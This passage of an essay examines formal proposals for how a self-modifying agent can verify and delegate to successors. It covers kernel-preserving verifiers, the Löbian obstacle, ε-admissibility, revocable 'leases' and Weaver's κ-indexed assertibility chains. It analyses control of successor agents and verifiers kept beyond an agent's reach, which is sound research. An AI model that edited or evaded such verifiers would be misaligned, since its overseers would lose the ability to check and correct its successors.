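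Passing the check also doesn't give the present agent a reason to hand over. Even if B has an intact kernel, the present agent still has to choose between B and the certain 60. The formalism uses E to make this choice, and it is hard to see what E could measure if it didn't depend on the change's consequences.

### Commitments that bind successors

*Delegation Invariance Theorem (DIT)*, the notes on a later paper, sets out an argument that no agent can coherently keep its own commitments while building a successor that ignores them. The paper treats delegation as a kind of self-modification and calls a change admissible only if the resulting agent still satisfies every commitment the present one has made. It adds a rule that a "reflectively closed" agent endorses only admissible changes. Every successor such an agent endorses therefore satisfies the agent's commitments, and the paper extends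 this result to chains of endorsed delegations.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the rule that an agent's commitments also bind its successor. The argument for the rule is that if a successor could drop a commitment, it was only ever advice. This is a plausible account of what "binding" means, since someone who has promised to keep a dog out of the garden breaks the promise by hiring a person to let it in. But the theorem only restricts what an agent can coherently endorse, so an agent that is wrong about its successor B can still endorse it in good faith.

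How hard it is to check a successor, B, depends on the commitment. "Record every choice before acting on it" may be easy to verify from B's program, but it has no bearing on which door pays. To verify "never open a door that does not pay", the present agent must show that B's decision rule secures a goal. If B acts on proofs in the present agent's own theory, the Löbian obstacle returns.

According to *Beyond Vingean Reflection*, the proposal avoids Löbian traps because changes that would destroy the kernel are undefined and so never appear as false statements. But the successor, B, will still need proofs when it checks its own successors, and the Löbian obstacle applies to the present agent's trust in those proofs.

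The result for chains also assumes that the commitments keep their meaning, or that the agent has a verified way to translate them. This assumption is the most likely to fail in situations the present agent cannot understand.

*Authorized Succession Integrity (ASI)*, notes on a follow-up paper, reports that all four of its experiments on authorised succession passed. These tested whether commitments stay binding and responsibility stays clear when a successor takes over, not whether the successor does well.

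### Checking the core

No program can decide, for every possible change, whether it preserves the kernel, for the same reason that none can recognise every improvement. The founding paper therefore proposes a verifier that never passes a harmful change but may reject harmless ones. The agent may change this verifier only by making it stricter, or by upgrading it with a proof that the new version is still sound.

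Some part of the system thus has to stay outside the agent's ordinary reach. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) similarly claims that self-modification in general needs a "supplement" outside the operation, and that the classical self-referential structure collapses if the modification extends to this supplement too. A protected verifier can be the fixed part, but someone other than the agent has to vouch for it.

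In the physical world, every action carries some risk to the kernel, so no action would pass a strict check. *Agency as Semantic Constraint*, the notes on the second paper, describes a weaker standard called ε-admissibility, which uses the probability that an action destroys the kernel. This probability is a forecast of an outcome, though a narrower one than an estimate of how well things will go, and the agent still needs a way to obtain it.

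The weaker standard also fits badly with the claim that losing the kernel has no value, not even a negative one. Suppose the limit ε on the risk of losing the kernel is 0.01. Successor X is worth 61 if the kernel survives and has a risk of 0.009, while successor Y is worth 60.9 and has a risk of 0.0001, so both pass. If the agent leaves futures without the kernel out of the comparison, it prefers X, accepting ninety times the risk for a gain of 0.1. To prefer Y, it would have to count the loss as bad, which is a category error under the theory.

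### Choosing the core

The Axionic texts list different contents for the kernel. *The Reflective Stability Theorem* lists a self that persists over time, the ability to represent alternative futures as one's own, and the ability to revise one's preferences. *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification*, from the same day, adds the recognition of agency in others with the same architecture. The founding paper, dated a day later, gives the three parts described above, which only partly match the other lists. A successor could pass on one list and fail on another, so someone has to decide which list is right.

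The reasons given are partly about consequences. *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* argues that fixed values make errors permanent, and that a mind unable to revise itself accumulates contradictions and cannot adapt. The founding paper also compares outcomes when it treats wrongly approving a change as catastrophic and wrongly rejecting one as acceptable.

Defining an agent as whatever has the kernel would avoid such reasons, but it wouldn't explain why anyone should want a successor to be an agent in that sense. *Axionic Agency — Interlude III* (2025) acknowledges that the framework does not ensure benevolent outcomes, and that a system authorised by destructive people will act destructively.

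So the proposal still relies on a forecast, but the designers make it instead of the agent. They judge once, in general terms, what tends to follow from keeping or losing the core, and the agent then checks whether each successor keeps it. This could save a great deal of work, but the check can only be as good as the designers' judgement.

### The cost of refusing

If the present agent cannot verify that a successor keeps the kernel, it must refuse. Whether refusing is safe depends on what happens if the agent stays as it is. In the two-door example, refusing guarantees 60. If it guaranteed only 20, and the agent had a credence of 0.5 in a B that it could not verify, refusing would lower its expected value by 30.

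The founding paper accepts that a verifier might reject every proposed change, and counts the resulting static agent as a stable equilibrium. Yet according to *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification*, a mind that cannot revise itself eventually stops functioning as an agent. If so, an agent that always refuses will also lose its kernel, though more slowly. Fallenstein and Soares had already warned that an agent with too weak a means of reasoning about successors cannot make even obviously good changes to itself.

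*Authority After Reflection*, notes on a post from January 2026, describes a way to let such an agent keep growing. The kernel keeps its authority and grants successors "leases" that limit what they may do and for how long. It checks that each successor stays within the terms of its lease, without following the successor's reasoning. Past a "competence horizon", the kernel cannot certify further growth.

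Leases can limit the damage from a bad successor, but to set the terms, the present agent needs some idea of what the successor could do within them. Revoking a lease also does not undo what the successor has already done, and a single turn is enough for it to make a harmful choice.

### An assistant that may prove but not act

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver suggests the more modest restriction of letting the second agent, B, think but not act. When B reports a theorem, the present agent has to accept only that one judgement, a case Weaver's assertibility predicate already handles. If B could act, the present agent would have to accept in advance every judgement B might make. A self-modifying machine could likewise limit which parts of its source code it may rewrite. For example, it might be free to improve its proof search but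 not the part that acts.

The present agent doesn't have to estimate how B would behave in control, because B never gets control. But the present agent still has to establish that opening a paying door serves its own goal.

The restriction removes much of what makes a successor useful. If the present agent takes a minute over each act, it can perform at most 1,440 a day, however fast B proves theorems. It can ask only questions it can formulate, so B cannot handle situations for it that the present agent does not understand. The present agent also cannot use B's judgement where B has no proof.

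Weaver regards the problem as much harder if the second agent may act. His own solution uses a series of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each greater by one than the next. The first agent may act only if it has proved that its action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, the second agent needs κ₂ times, and so on. The argument for activating the second agent is short:

1. The second agent will act only on a proof that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over.
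2. Whatever the system proves is assertible, which adds one layer. Activating the second agent therefore makes the goal assertible κ₂ + 1 times over.
3. This is κ₁ times, so the first agent may activate it.

All the agents can use the same formal system, and the chain need not end. But ordinary numbers can't fit an endless chain, because they would have to keep falling forever. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution. The first agent also still approves the second on the basis of an outcome, that the goal is achieved.

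### Whether the requirement is a defect

An agent that chooses by consequences can reply directly to the original objection. Handing over to a successor is an act, and so are refusing and adopting a rule against unverified successors. If the agent compares all its other acts by their expected results, it should assess handing over the same way.

LessWrong's *reflective degree of freedom* gives the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, much as Omohundro's book-loving agent refuses the goal of burning books. Gandhi foresees that he would kill, but he doesn't need to know whom or how to refuse the pill. He could, on similar grounds, refuse a pill that would destroy his capacity to reflect, without treating the question of whether to take it as undefined.

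An agent could rule out certain successors whatever the consequences, as some people refuse to consider betraying a friend, and it would need no forecast to reject them. It would still need a reason to hand over control to a successor it permits instead of keeping control itself.

The reply seems right that needing an assessment is not a defect in the schemes. But it does not provide the assessment, and an agent that needs a value for c may have no good way to find one. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a prior can account for the flaws in a proposal that has been highly optimised to score well under that same prior. If the present agent picks the most promising of a million candidates, that candidate may well have ranked first because of an error in the forecast.

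A sound check does not have this weakness, because every candidate that passes has the property it checks for, however many the agent has tried. The present agent could therefore use a check like the Axionic one to reject candidates, and then estimate whether handing control to any of the rest is worth more than keeping it.
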